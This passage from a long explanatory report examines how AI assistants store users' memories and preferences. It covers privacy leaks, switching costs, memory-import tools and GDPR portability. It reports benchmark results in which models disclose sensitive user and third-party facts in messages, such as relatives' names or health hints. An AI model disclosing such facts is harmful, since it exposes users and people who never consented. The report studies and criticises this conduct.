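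GPT-5 usually found the right subject but not the right details within it. In messages to a university's financial aid office, it shared 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also leaked 14% of those it should have withheld. A stricter instruction reduced the leaks but also made GPT-5 leave out more of the necessary facts. GPT-5's scores may be slightly too high, because it also supplied the labels used for scoring.

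Newer models rarely state a secret outright if the company tells them not to overshare, but it can often be inferred from their replies. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models memories that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble, and had them answer routine messages about hotels, transport and meals. Another model read only the reply and made three guesses about the sender. The researchers counted a leak if any of five replies revealed the attribute, and subtracted the rate of correct guesses when the memory held nothing sensitive.

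| Model, told not to overshare | Named the attribute | Reader could guess it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Many of the clues came from the assistant trying to be helpful. An assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes might ask for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, although the coordinator had only asked about the booking. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant could ask whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medicine, and get the user's approval before sending anything that might still reveal the condition. Approving a message would take a few seconds, which seems worthwhile for mail to an employer but excessive for a dinner reservation.

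An assistant can also reveal private information by combining details from separate chats. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who saves the date of an appointment, mentions a booking code in another chat, and later comes across a directory entry showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the chats show who is going to counselling, where and when, and the assistant may include this in a packing list. A company that screened each chat for sensitive content would find nothing to remove, because each is harmless alone.

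Yang and colleagues built 288 such cases and tested them mainly on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model stated the full connection in 22.9% of cases when it had complete transcripts in its context. When it had only retrieved notes or records, the rate fell to between 5.9% and 13.9%, depending on which of six memory systems supplied them, but no system eliminated the problem.

Training can affect how readily a model discloses personal information where it doesn't belong. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small model to follow contextual integrity, and the share of facts it leaked on the CIMemories tasks fell from about 26% to under 5%. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model to be more helpful can make such disclosures more likely, as when a model mentions an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

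Style preferences can also leak into messages meant for other people. A user who likes blunt answers, for example, may not want a blunt letter to the tax office. *BenchPreS* tests whether models drop a user's preferences in messages where they would be out of place, and finds that even leading models struggle to do so.

### Other routes out of the profile

**Shared accounts.** Tom's Guide's *Think twice before sharing your AI subscription* warns that sharing an assistant account is unlike sharing a Netflix password, because the account stores what people have typed and may remember their preferences. Anyone who borrows it can read old chats or ask what the assistant knows. Unlike a browser history, memory can also shape new answers, so a brother who uses his sister's account to ask for birthday ideas may get an answer based on her pregnancy. The assistant may also learn its defaults from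 the borrower instead of the owner.

Users can also expose chats by sharing links to them. *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer* (Staunstrup, 2026) reports that thousands of Claude conversations, some containing medical records, appeared in Google searches in July 2026. Anthropic has since fixed the problem, and similar leaks had already happened at OpenAI, Meta and Grok.

**Data breaches.** In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found that the AI service 302.ai had left 17.6 million files exposed online. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the files included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, though nobody has confirmed that a malicious outsider opened the files. The same month, OpenAI fixed a flaw that could have let an attacker read a user's private ChatGPT conversations if the user opened a shared link. According to InternetUA's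 *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), the researchers who found the flaw tested it only on their own accounts.

A thief would probably find a user's profile more useful than the chats behind it, because the profile condenses years of transcripts, much of them about everyday matters such as wine stains and spreadsheets, into a page about that person.

**Courts, governments and employers.** Legal proceedings and workplace tools can also give others access to chats (Tech Times UK, *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets*, 2026). In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted, though those users had no part in the dispute. A company can only hand over what it has, so storing chats for longer increases what a court can demand.

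**Advertising.** Chats reveal what people want more directly than their clicks do, and OpenAI may use them to choose advertisements for European users who consent. If the company shows an advertisement only to people worried about debt, the advertiser may learn something about a user who clicks on it, even without seeing the profile. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes a model bill, endorsed by dozens of civil society groups, that raises the question of whether companies may use a chatbot's inferences for advertising.

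A stored profile can include information about people who never agreed to it. A user who asks how to handle a colleague's drinking tells the assistant about the colleague's health, but the colleague does not know about the record and has no settings to control it. In one test, Jarin and colleagues prompted Gemini to send e-mails that drew on its stored memory about an invented user. It revealed the stored fact in 31.9% of cases, and the leaked facts included relatives' names and the mother's maiden name. The prompts were designed to provoke leaks, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. None of the controls that companies offer to users would help the relatives.

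### How much of this a default needs

A default style requires very little of this information. *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces the four headings of ChatGPT's summary of Willison's chats. Only one of them, "Assistant Response Preferences", is needed to answer the way a user likes.

An assistant with ten style settings and three options for each, such as short, medium and long answers, would allow 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. If a billion users were divided evenly among these, about 17,000 people would share each one. Real users would cluster, so a rare combination might belong to only a few people. But a thief who obtained the settings would learn how someone likes to read and almost nothing else about their life.

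Preferences in free text can reveal much more. An instruction such as "Never mention calories" suggests an eating disorder, and a request for very simple wording may suggest a disability. Deleting the name of the condition isn't enough to hide it. When Huang and colleagues removed words such as "diabetes" from GPT-6.1 Sol's memories but kept details such as insulin supplies, readers could guess the attribute on their first try almost as often as before (20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0%).

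The assistant does need the conversation at the moment when it learns the preference, but it doesn't need to keep it. If the programmer asked for bare code in eleven conversations and for an explanation in two, the product could store just those two counts. A standard estimate of the chance that she wants bare code next time is

(11 + 1) / (11 + 2 + 2) = 0.8

Adding one to each count keeps the estimate from reaching certainty on little evidence. Deleting all thirteen transcripts would not change the estimate. To let the default expire or adapt to context, the product would also need two small fields for the date of her latest request and the kind of task.

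### What each protection saves and costs

Storing only settings protects users from nearly every kind of leak described above, because a breach, a court order or a careless e-mail can reveal only what the company still has. But it also means nobody can go back and reinterpret the evidence. If the system took a user's "just give me the code" as a wish for short answers in general, it has no transcript to check when she complains that her recipes are too short. It would also miss indirect signs that her preferences have changed. In tests by Li and colleagues, models judged changed preferences better from full conversations than from notes. Nor can a system that stores only settings help someone who wants it to remember a gluten allergy. A company could offer style settings to everyone and a memory for facts only to those who ask.

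Separate profiles for work, health and home come closest to what contextual integrity requires. If the health profile never enters the context of a work e-mail, the model can't leak it there. Claude's project memories already allow this for people who organise their chats into projects. But users have to do the sorting, and may have to repeat preferences that apply everywhere. Some tasks, such as requesting medical leave, also need facts from more than one profile. Separation doesn't help when the facts a task needs and the facts that are inappropriate to share belong to the same subject, as with GPT-5 and the financial aid office.

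Dividing a profile can also make its notes unintelligible. Hannoon and colleagues point to a CIMemories profile in which an early note names the user as Troy Salzar and a later one about his girlfriend refers to him only as "he". If a system files the two notes separately, a model reading only the second can't identify him.

Expiry dates limit how many notes accumulate. A product that saves 20 notes a month will hold 720 after three years, but only 120 if each note lapses after six months, so a breach would expose a sixth as much. Fewer notes should also mean fewer mistakes in messages, since GPT-5's violations on the CIMemories tasks rose steadily as the researchers added inappropriate facts to its memory. However, users have to repeat things that have lapsed, which is most burdensome for facts that never change, such as an allergy. It makes sense to let facts lapse sooner than style settings,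 which reveal less.

Expiry works only if the company actually deletes the notes. Jarin and colleagues deleted all chats and memories, then two days later asked direct questions about facts that had been mentioned without words such as "remember". ChatGPT still revealed the right fact in 27% of its answers, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days for some deletions, so the facts may have disappeared later.

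Keeping the profile on the user's own device would protect it from a breach of the company's servers and leave the company with less to give a court. Jarin and colleagues propose this for highly sensitive memories. But if the model runs on the company's servers, the device has to send the relevant notes with each question, so the company still sees whatever the assistant uses. The user could also lose the profile along with the phone, and would need a way to copy it to a laptop. Anyone who shares the device might also find the profile more easily. Encrypted storage is a partial alternative. CyberInsider reports that Proton says its assistant Lumo keeps no conversation logs and protects chats with encryption that Proton cannot unlock.

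Query rewriting removes personal details before the assistant receives the message. Dash and colleagues trained models to turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. The paper reports that over 94% of the rewritten queries prevented attribution to the user, but that figure is based on about 36 queries and on GPT-4o's judgement of whether the original or the rewritten version was more private. A rewritten query can be more private than the original and still reveal a good deal, especially if it comes from a named account that asks about cannabis every week. Two of the researchers judged that the rewriting preserved the usefulness of the answer in 87% to 91% of cases.

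The rewriting would have to happen on the user's device, since otherwise the company would still receive the original. It also removes details that should change the answer, such as an age in a question about a drug dose. Rewriting should preserve style preferences better than facts. "Just give me the code" contains nothing personal to remove, so an assistant could still learn from rewritten messages that a programmer wants code without explanation.

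## The cost of leaving an assistant that has learned your preferences

After a year of corrections, the programmer's assistant sends her code without explanation unless she is working in Rust, and it still warns her about deleted files. Then another company releases a better assistant. It has none of her history, so if she switches, she will spend the first weeks typing "just give me the code" again. Economists call this kind of loss a switching cost, and they worked out how it affects competition long before chat assistants existed.

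### Why companies compete hardest for new customers

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces switching costs to any investment that a customer makes in one seller and would have to repeat with the next. Someone who changes banks has to close one account and open another, someone who changes software has to learn the new program, and a passenger who changes airlines loses progress towards a free flight. The programmer's corrections are a similar investment because each one, though it takes seconds to type, improves only the assistant she gave it to.

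The better an assistant learns its users' preferences, the more they lose by leaving. Airlines design frequent-flyer programmes to keep passengers, but an assistant that learns from its users would tie them to it even if a charity ran it and nobody intended that effect.

A company can charge captive customers more or give them less, and contracts rarely prevent this because they usually cover only the present. The programmer's subscription may fix this month's price but not next year's price, usage limits or advertisements. Companies know that captive customers will be profitable later, so they compete hard to win them. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, call this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing.

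Suppose two companies offer equally good assistants, each spends $100 a year to serve a user, and switching costs the user $30 in lost time. In the second year, the user's company can charge her almost $130, because switching to a rival that charges $100 would cost her $130 in total. Both companies foresee the extra $30, so they compete for her in the first year until the price falls to $70. She pays about $200 over the two years, the same as if switching were free.

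Klemperer says that customers do not usually do so well. Companies concentrate on the customers they already have and make little effort to win their rivals'. Buyers who expect to be captive later are less impressed by a low price now, so companies have less reason to offer one. Companies may also compete through wasteful marketing. He concedes that there was little convincing evidence from real markets when he wrote, but the few laboratory experiments suggested that switching costs raise profits.

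A company that has to charge old and new customers the same price compromises between exploiting the old ones and attracting new ones. If it has many captive customers, it leans towards a high price, which Klemperer calls the "fat-cat" effect. This leaves room for a small newcomer to win people who have never bought the product. Winning other companies' customers is much harder, because the newcomer has to make up for what they lose by switching. As more people come to have an assistant that has learned their preferences, companies have to grow by winning customers from each other, which gives them a reason to build import tools.

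Some companies have made switching harder on purpose. Gillette repeatedly changed the design of its razors so that other manufacturers' blades would not fit. An assistant company could do something similar by removing an export button or storing profiles in a form that only its own software can use. Farrell and Klemperer think companies probably choose incompatibility too often, and favour public policy that encourages compatible products.

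Leaving an assistant is easier in one respect than leaving a social network, because the programmer doesn't have to persuade anyone to come with her. A social network is worth more to each member when their friends use it too, which economists call a network effect, so a member who leaves alone loses touch with people. The programmer loses less by changing assistants if she can take what the old one learned with her.

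### What leaving costs the programmer

Suppose that an assistant fitted to her saves one minute per conversation, and that a new one catches up evenly over 200 conversations. She loses a full minute in the first conversation, half a minute in the hundredth and nothing after the two-hundredth. If s is the saving per conversation and N is the number of conversations the new assistant needs to catch up, her total loss is

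s × N / 2 = 1 × 200 / 2 = 100 minutes

If the new assistant is otherwise better by g minutes per conversation, she recovers the loss after

(s × N / 2) / g conversations

With g = 0.2, this takes 500 conversations, or almost a year at ten a week. An import that halves the loss reduces this to 250 conversations.

| What she brings with her | Total loss | Conversations needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|
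| Nothing | 100 minutes | 500 |
| An import that halves the loss | 50 minutes | 250 |
| An import that puts the new assistant where it would be after 100 conversations | 25 minutes | 125 |

The last import does more than halve the loss because it skips the hundred worst conversations.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a short trial can mislead her. The new assistant's advantage of 0.2 minutes doesn't outweigh its poorer fit until conversation 160. In a month's trial, she would have about 40 conversations, all slower than with her old assistant. She may reasonably conclude that the old one is better, although she would save time over two years by switching.

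The time it takes to switch assistants lets a company make its service slightly worse without losing users. If a user expects to have another 1,000 conversations and switching would take her 100 minutes, switching is worthwhile only if the new assistant saves her more than six seconds per conversation. Her current company could therefore show a six-second advertisement in each conversation without giving her a reason to leave for an otherwise equal product.

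This kind of lock-in matters most when assistants are about equally good. A rival that saves a user an extra minute and a half per conversation is better from the first day, before it has learned her preferences. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a report from a workshop on portable memory, predicts that companies will compete less on the quality of their models' reasoning and more on what they know about each person. If so, switching costs will matter more as models become more alike.

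The calculation also assumes that the old assistant still suits her. If it follows preferences she gave up long ago, a new assistant's common default may suit her better, so she could gain as well as lose by leaving.

### What she can take with her

Most of what an assistant knows about a user is stored outside the model. The Data Transfer Initiative, which works with technology companies on ways to move personal data between services, describes an AI agent in *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) as a model plus a "harness". The harness is everything around the model, including its tools, memory and the limits on what it may do. It loads the user's data into the context before the model answers, so in principle another company's harness could load the same data. In practice, companies sell the model and the harness as one product, which makes them harder to separate.

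| What the old assistant has | How she can get it out | What a new assistant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Download an archive | Infer her preferences again, if it accepts the file |
| Written instructions and saved notes | Copy them | Follow them at once |
| A written summary | Copy it, or ask the assistant to print it | Follow it, without the details the summary omits |
| Inferences that the settings don't show | Ask the assistant to list them | Use whatever the assistant lists |
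| Behaviour fitted into a model's weights | No practical way | Nothing, unless it runs the same model |

Transcripts of a user's past conversations contain the most evidence of her preferences, including hints of changes that notes tend to omit. But the new assistant has to infer her preferences again from scratch, and if she didn't object to the old assistant's long answers, it may wrongly take her silence as approval.

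In tests by Jarin and colleagues, ChatGPT showed only about half of what it had kept, so copying the settings page would miss a good deal. The programmer also can't easily write down what is missing, because she stops noticing a default once it works. If she had a list of ten learned style preferences, she could retype them for any assistant in a few minutes.

Preferences stored as weights are the hardest to move to another assistant. Under the principles in DTI's *AI & Data Portability*, the right to move data should exclude model weights that are not specific to the user, but include personal data that a company uses to customise its service. Weights fitted to one person fall somewhere between the two. If a company scored answers using a dozen weights for features such as length and headings, another company could use those weights only if it measured the same features. If the company had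 instead adjusted a large model to the user, the changes would be useless in a different model.

### The import tools of 2026

Willison (2026) observed that Claude's memory import feature, which appeared at the beginning of March 2026, is a prompt. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains the steps. The user copies the prompt from Claude and pastes it into the old assistant to request every stored memory and anything else learned from past chats, with dates and in the user's own words where possible. The prompt covers instructions about tone and format, personal details, projects, tools, and corrections, and ends with a question about whether the list is complete. The user then pastes the answer into Claude's settings, and Claude extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries that the user can review.

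This method doesn't need the old company's help, and it can reveal saved details that the user didn't know about. When DeepakNess (2026), a blogger, tried the prompt in Gemini, it listed the model of a small computer he owned and an automation program he had once asked about, and he was surprised that Gemini had saved such details. But the list may be incomplete, because the old assistant can overlook a memory and still confirm that it has listed everything.

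The request for exact words is especially useful for learned defaults, because Claude can judge the scope of a preference better from "Just give me the code" than from "values brevity".

Anthropic promises on its product page, *Switch to Claude without starting over*, that after an import "your first conversation feels like your hundredth". In the worked example, that would cut the programmer's loss from 100 minutes to 25. But on its help page, the company calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may not always incorporate them and may drop personal details unrelated to work. Her preference for bare code would therefore be more likely to carry over than her preference for short recipes.

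Users can take their memories out of Claude by copying them from the settings or asking Claude to write them out word for word.

Google followed on March 26. Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, announced two tools for Gemini, one for memories and one for chat history. The memory tool works by copying and pasting, like Claude's, and brings over the user's main preferences, relationships and personal context, according to Google's *Make the switch* (2026), a version of the announcement for the Arab world. To transfer chat history, the user exports an archive from the old service and uploads it to Gemini. Android Authority notes that Gemini doesn't connect to other assistants directly, so users have to do both steps by hand. Gemini also doesn't accept project files, or images and other files that the old assistant generated, according to Thurrott's *Google Makes it Easier to Switch to Gemini*,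 so someone who keeps her work in projects would lose part of it.

Tech and Social Cohesion (2026), in *How to Divorce Your Chatbot*, report that Meta now accepts chat files from other services too.

A pasted list carries over the old system's conclusions along with the user's words. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) uses the example of Google's own demonstration, in which the pasted text describes itself as "a durable synthesis" of a person's memories. Gaertner objects that such a log contains more of what a system decided people meant than of what they said. The programmer's remark may be reworded three times: in the old assistant's note, in its answer to the export prompt, and in the new assistant's entry. If each rewording kept the right scope 90% of the time, the preference would arrive intact only 73% of the time (0.9³).

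### Formats and shared stores

DTI has published a common format for conversation histories that covers messages, context and metadata. It worked on an early version with Inflection, the company behind the chatbot Pi. *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (DTI, 2024) says the next steps are to persuade other companies to accept imports and to build direct server-to-server transfers. A common format matters more for years of transcripts, where the new service has to know who wrote each line and when, than for a page of pasted notes, which a language model can read in almost any layout.

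Moving personal data to a new product can become routine, as it has with web browsers. DTI's *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024) notes that people who install a new browser can import their history and cookies from the old one. In September 2026, DTI called progress for assistants "inconsistent and very incomplete".

Another approach is to keep the profile outside every assistant, so that a user who changes assistants has nothing to move. Stanford HAI describes such a design, the Human Context Protocol, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab is developing as the basis for portable memory. It stores readable entries, each with its source, date, category and confidence level. When an assistant requests information, one component checks what the assistant may see and another selects only the entries needed for the task. A log records every access, and the user can withdraw permission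 at any time.

In Stanford HAI's example, a pupil named Alice moves from one mathematics program to another. She lets the new program see only her mathematics results and how she likes to learn. The program starts at the right level on the first day and saves her later progress to her own data store. Similarly, the programmer could let a new coding assistant read her coding preferences but not her recipes or health information.

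The protocol also separates what a user declared from what a model inferred. This would prevent assistants from mistaking a guess for an instruction, which is more likely after an ordinary export moves the guess to a second company.

Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) propose something similar in *Protocols and Power*. The user chooses a memory hub, and assistants connect to it through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data. A simpler version already works for people with some technical skill. The Next Web's *LLMs remember your code, not your life* describes a user-owned folder of plain text files that several assistants can read.

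Earlier attempts at user-controlled data stores mostly failed to spread. Stanford HAI attributes this to the difficulty of running them, a lack of compatible services, and the effort of entering data by hand. Assistants reduce that effort because they can write entries during ordinary conversation. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the companies with the richest user profiles still have the least reason to take part.

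### Whether the new assistant would behave like the old one

Even a perfect copy of the programmer's notes may not reproduce her old assistant's default behaviour, because models respond differently to the same notes. In *PersonaMem-v3*, for example, a written memory improved Gemini 3.5 Flash's restraint but mostly worsened GPT-5.5's.

Many preferences make sense only in relation to the old assistant. Suppose it wrote 400-word answers by default, a user wanted 250, and it noted "prefers shorter answers". A new assistant that writes 250 words by default already suits her. If she imports the note, it may cut its answers to 150. A note that gave a length in words would avoid this, but people rarely express preferences that way.

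Researchers could measure the value of an import by having users judge answers to the same questions from the old assistant, the new one with the import, and the new one without it. If A is the share of answers that suit the user, the part of the old fit that the import recovers is

(A with import − A without) / (A old − A without)

Suppose 85% of the old assistant's answers suited a user, compared with 60% of the new assistant's answers without the imported notes and 75% with them. The import would then recover 15 of the 25 percentage points lost by switching, or 60%. A negative result would mean that the new assistant's answers suited her less with the notes than without them. Companies that advertise imports could run this test on volunteers and publish the result.

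### What European law lets users take

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people the right to receive personal data they have provided to a company, in a structured and machine-readable format. They can also have the company send it directly to another company where technically feasible. The right applies only to automated processing that relies on consent or a contract.

The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) explains that "provided" is usually read to cover what people typed and what a service observed about them, but not what it inferred or generated. The programmer's message "just give me the code" is therefore covered, as is a record that she usually writes on a laptop. A note that she is an experienced programmer is not covered if the assistant inferred it.

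A note such as "wants code without explanation" is harder to classify, because she said something close to it and a model then generalised it. Most of the saved memories that Dash and colleagues studied seem to restate something the user had said. Users have a right to take most of their saved notes with them if a restatement counts as provided data, but may have a right to hardly any if it counts as the system's output.

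The argument for including inferences in a transfer is that they save the user time. Without them, she gets thousands of pages of transcripts, and the new assistant has to start learning again. The inferences also came from her own words, and DTI's principles would include them where the company uses them to customise its service. A company can reply that it paid for the analysis, that a competitor should not get it for free, and that moving inferences also spreads errors. The objection about paying for the analysis is weaker for a preference about answer length, which took little analysis, than for a detailed psychological profile. The risk of spreading errors is a reason to let the user check the inferences before the company transfers them.

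Two users with the same learned default could have different rights to move it, because the right to portability also depends on the company's legal ground for processing the data. The right covers Gemini's Memory, for which Google relies on consent, but not the personalisation for which OpenAI relies on legitimate interests. It covers the chats themselves on both assistants, because both companies process them under a contract in order to answer.

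The separate right of access partly fills this gap because it also covers inferences. A user can request a copy of them and take it to another service herself, but the company doesn't have to send it there or supply it in a form that another assistant can easily import.

Direct transfer remains rare even where the law requires it. In *A turning point for AI portability*, DTI doubts that technical feasibility is still an obstacle. The Open Markets Institute and others have asked the European Commission to bring virtual assistants and chatbots under the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to offer continuous, real-time access to the data that users provide or generate. DTI notes that selling the model and the harness as one product at least lets regulators hold a single company responsible for the transfer.

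### Whether memory is keeping people where they are

Using an assistant for a long time doesn't prove that a user is locked in. The programmer may have kept hers because she likes it, because she never thought about the alternatives, or because switching would take her 100 minutes. She is locked in only if she stays because of the switching time and another assistant would serve her better.

The claim that memory discourages people from switching assistants comes largely from observers and competitors. Android Authority suggests that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep their memory and chat history, and that this helped ChatGPT because it came first. Sanglaji writes that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you can feel "daunting". Google has an interest in making this claim, but it also spent money on an import tool, which suggests that it believes it. Economic theory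 predicts that a challenger would offer such a tool, because a company trying to win customers from a leader gains more from compatibility than the leader does.

There is also evidence that people leave. DTI reported in March 2026 that users were choosing assistants more for their values than for their performance, sometimes in quick reaction to the news, and that companies and commenters were helping them move their data. DTI gave no numbers, so we don't know how many others wanted to leave but stayed. The people who moved may also have had little to lose. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* reminds readers that chatbots work perfectly well without remembering anything, but this is more true for occasional users than for someone with a year of projects.

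Using several assistants at once weakens lock-in, even if the user doesn't leave any of them. If the programmer sends one conversation in five to a rival, she can judge it while the old assistant handles the rest. The rival still needs 200 conversations to catch up, which would take almost two years at two a week. Each assistant also sees only part of her behaviour. One she uses only for work may learn nothing about how she likes her recipes, so she would lose less by dropping it.

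An older version of ChatGPT's memory was on by default everywhere except the EU, according to BGR, and researchers could use this difference to test whether memory causes lock-in. If it does, users outside the EU should have been slower to leave after a price rise or a better rival's launch than similar users inside it. Researchers would have to allow for other differences between the markets, so a better test would switch memory on for a random half of new users and compare how many in each half leave within a year.

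On present evidence, a preference for short answers or bare code probably keeps few people from switching assistants, because they can restate it in a sentence if they remember it. Years of projects and personal history are a more plausible cause of lock-in, since the user can't retype them and current imports transfer only part of them. Stanford HAI warns that switching costs will rise if a handful of model companies hold most people's context.

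### The conflict between portability and privacy

An export makes it easier to leave an assistant because it gathers everything in one place, but this also makes it dangerous. A user's diagnosis, salary and family quarrels, previously scattered over hundreds of chats, end up in a single file. Tech and Social Cohesion describes the danger in a conflict zone, where soldiers at a checkpoint might find such a file on someone's phone.

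A thief could use Claude's import prompt as effectively as the laptop's owner. With a minute at the unlocked laptop, the thief could paste the prompt into an assistant and get a list of the owner's job, location, family and projects.

Moving to a new assistant also creates more copies of a user's data. The old company keeps its records until she deletes them, the new company gets its own copy, and the exported file may stay in a downloads folder for years. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks rises from 1% to about 3%. The new company's rules, including those on training, apply to whatever she brings. A chat she had kept out of training at the old company may become training data at the new one if she overlooks the setting for this.

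Direct transfers between companies avoid leaving a file on the user's laptop, but a fake service could offer to "import your memories" and keep them. Zweifel-Keegan (2024), in *Portable Trust*, argues that portability brings significant risks to privacy and security and needs consistent legal, technical and operational safeguards. The Data Transfer Initiative runs a register of companies whose security and consent practices it has checked, which a service can consult before sending data. Such checks protect users, but a dominant company could use slow or demanding checks to keep its customers from leaving.

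The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, built a tool called Selective Memory to show that users can move some chats and leave others behind. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, the tool reads a ChatGPT or Claude archive on the user's own device and flags conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user chooses which conversations to keep and what to black out, then gets a cleaned file for the new service. For now, users have to install the programming language Python and go through the conversations one by one.

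The tool uses keywords and simple patterns to find sensitive chats, so it may miss one that hints at a condition without naming it. What counts as sensitive also varies by place. Tech and Social Cohesion points out that ethnicity or attendance at a protest can be far more dangerous to reveal in Goma or Aleppo than the tool's categories suggest.

Moving a learned default to a new assistant takes much less information than a full export contains. Anthropic lets users edit its prompt before they paste it, so the programmer could delete the lines about personal details and projects and keep those about instructions, preferences and corrections. The result might be a dozen sentences about code, length and tone, short enough for her to read and correct before she hands them over. The new assistant would then have most of her defaults and almost no information about her private life. She would have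 to add facts about a gluten allergy or a long project herself.

The Human Context Protocol applies the same limit automatically by giving each assistant only what a task requires. But the store would hold everything permanently, which would make it a more attractive target than a file that exists for an afternoon. Withdrawing permission also stops only future access. The programmer can see from the log that an assistant read her preferences in June, but not whether the company kept a copy.
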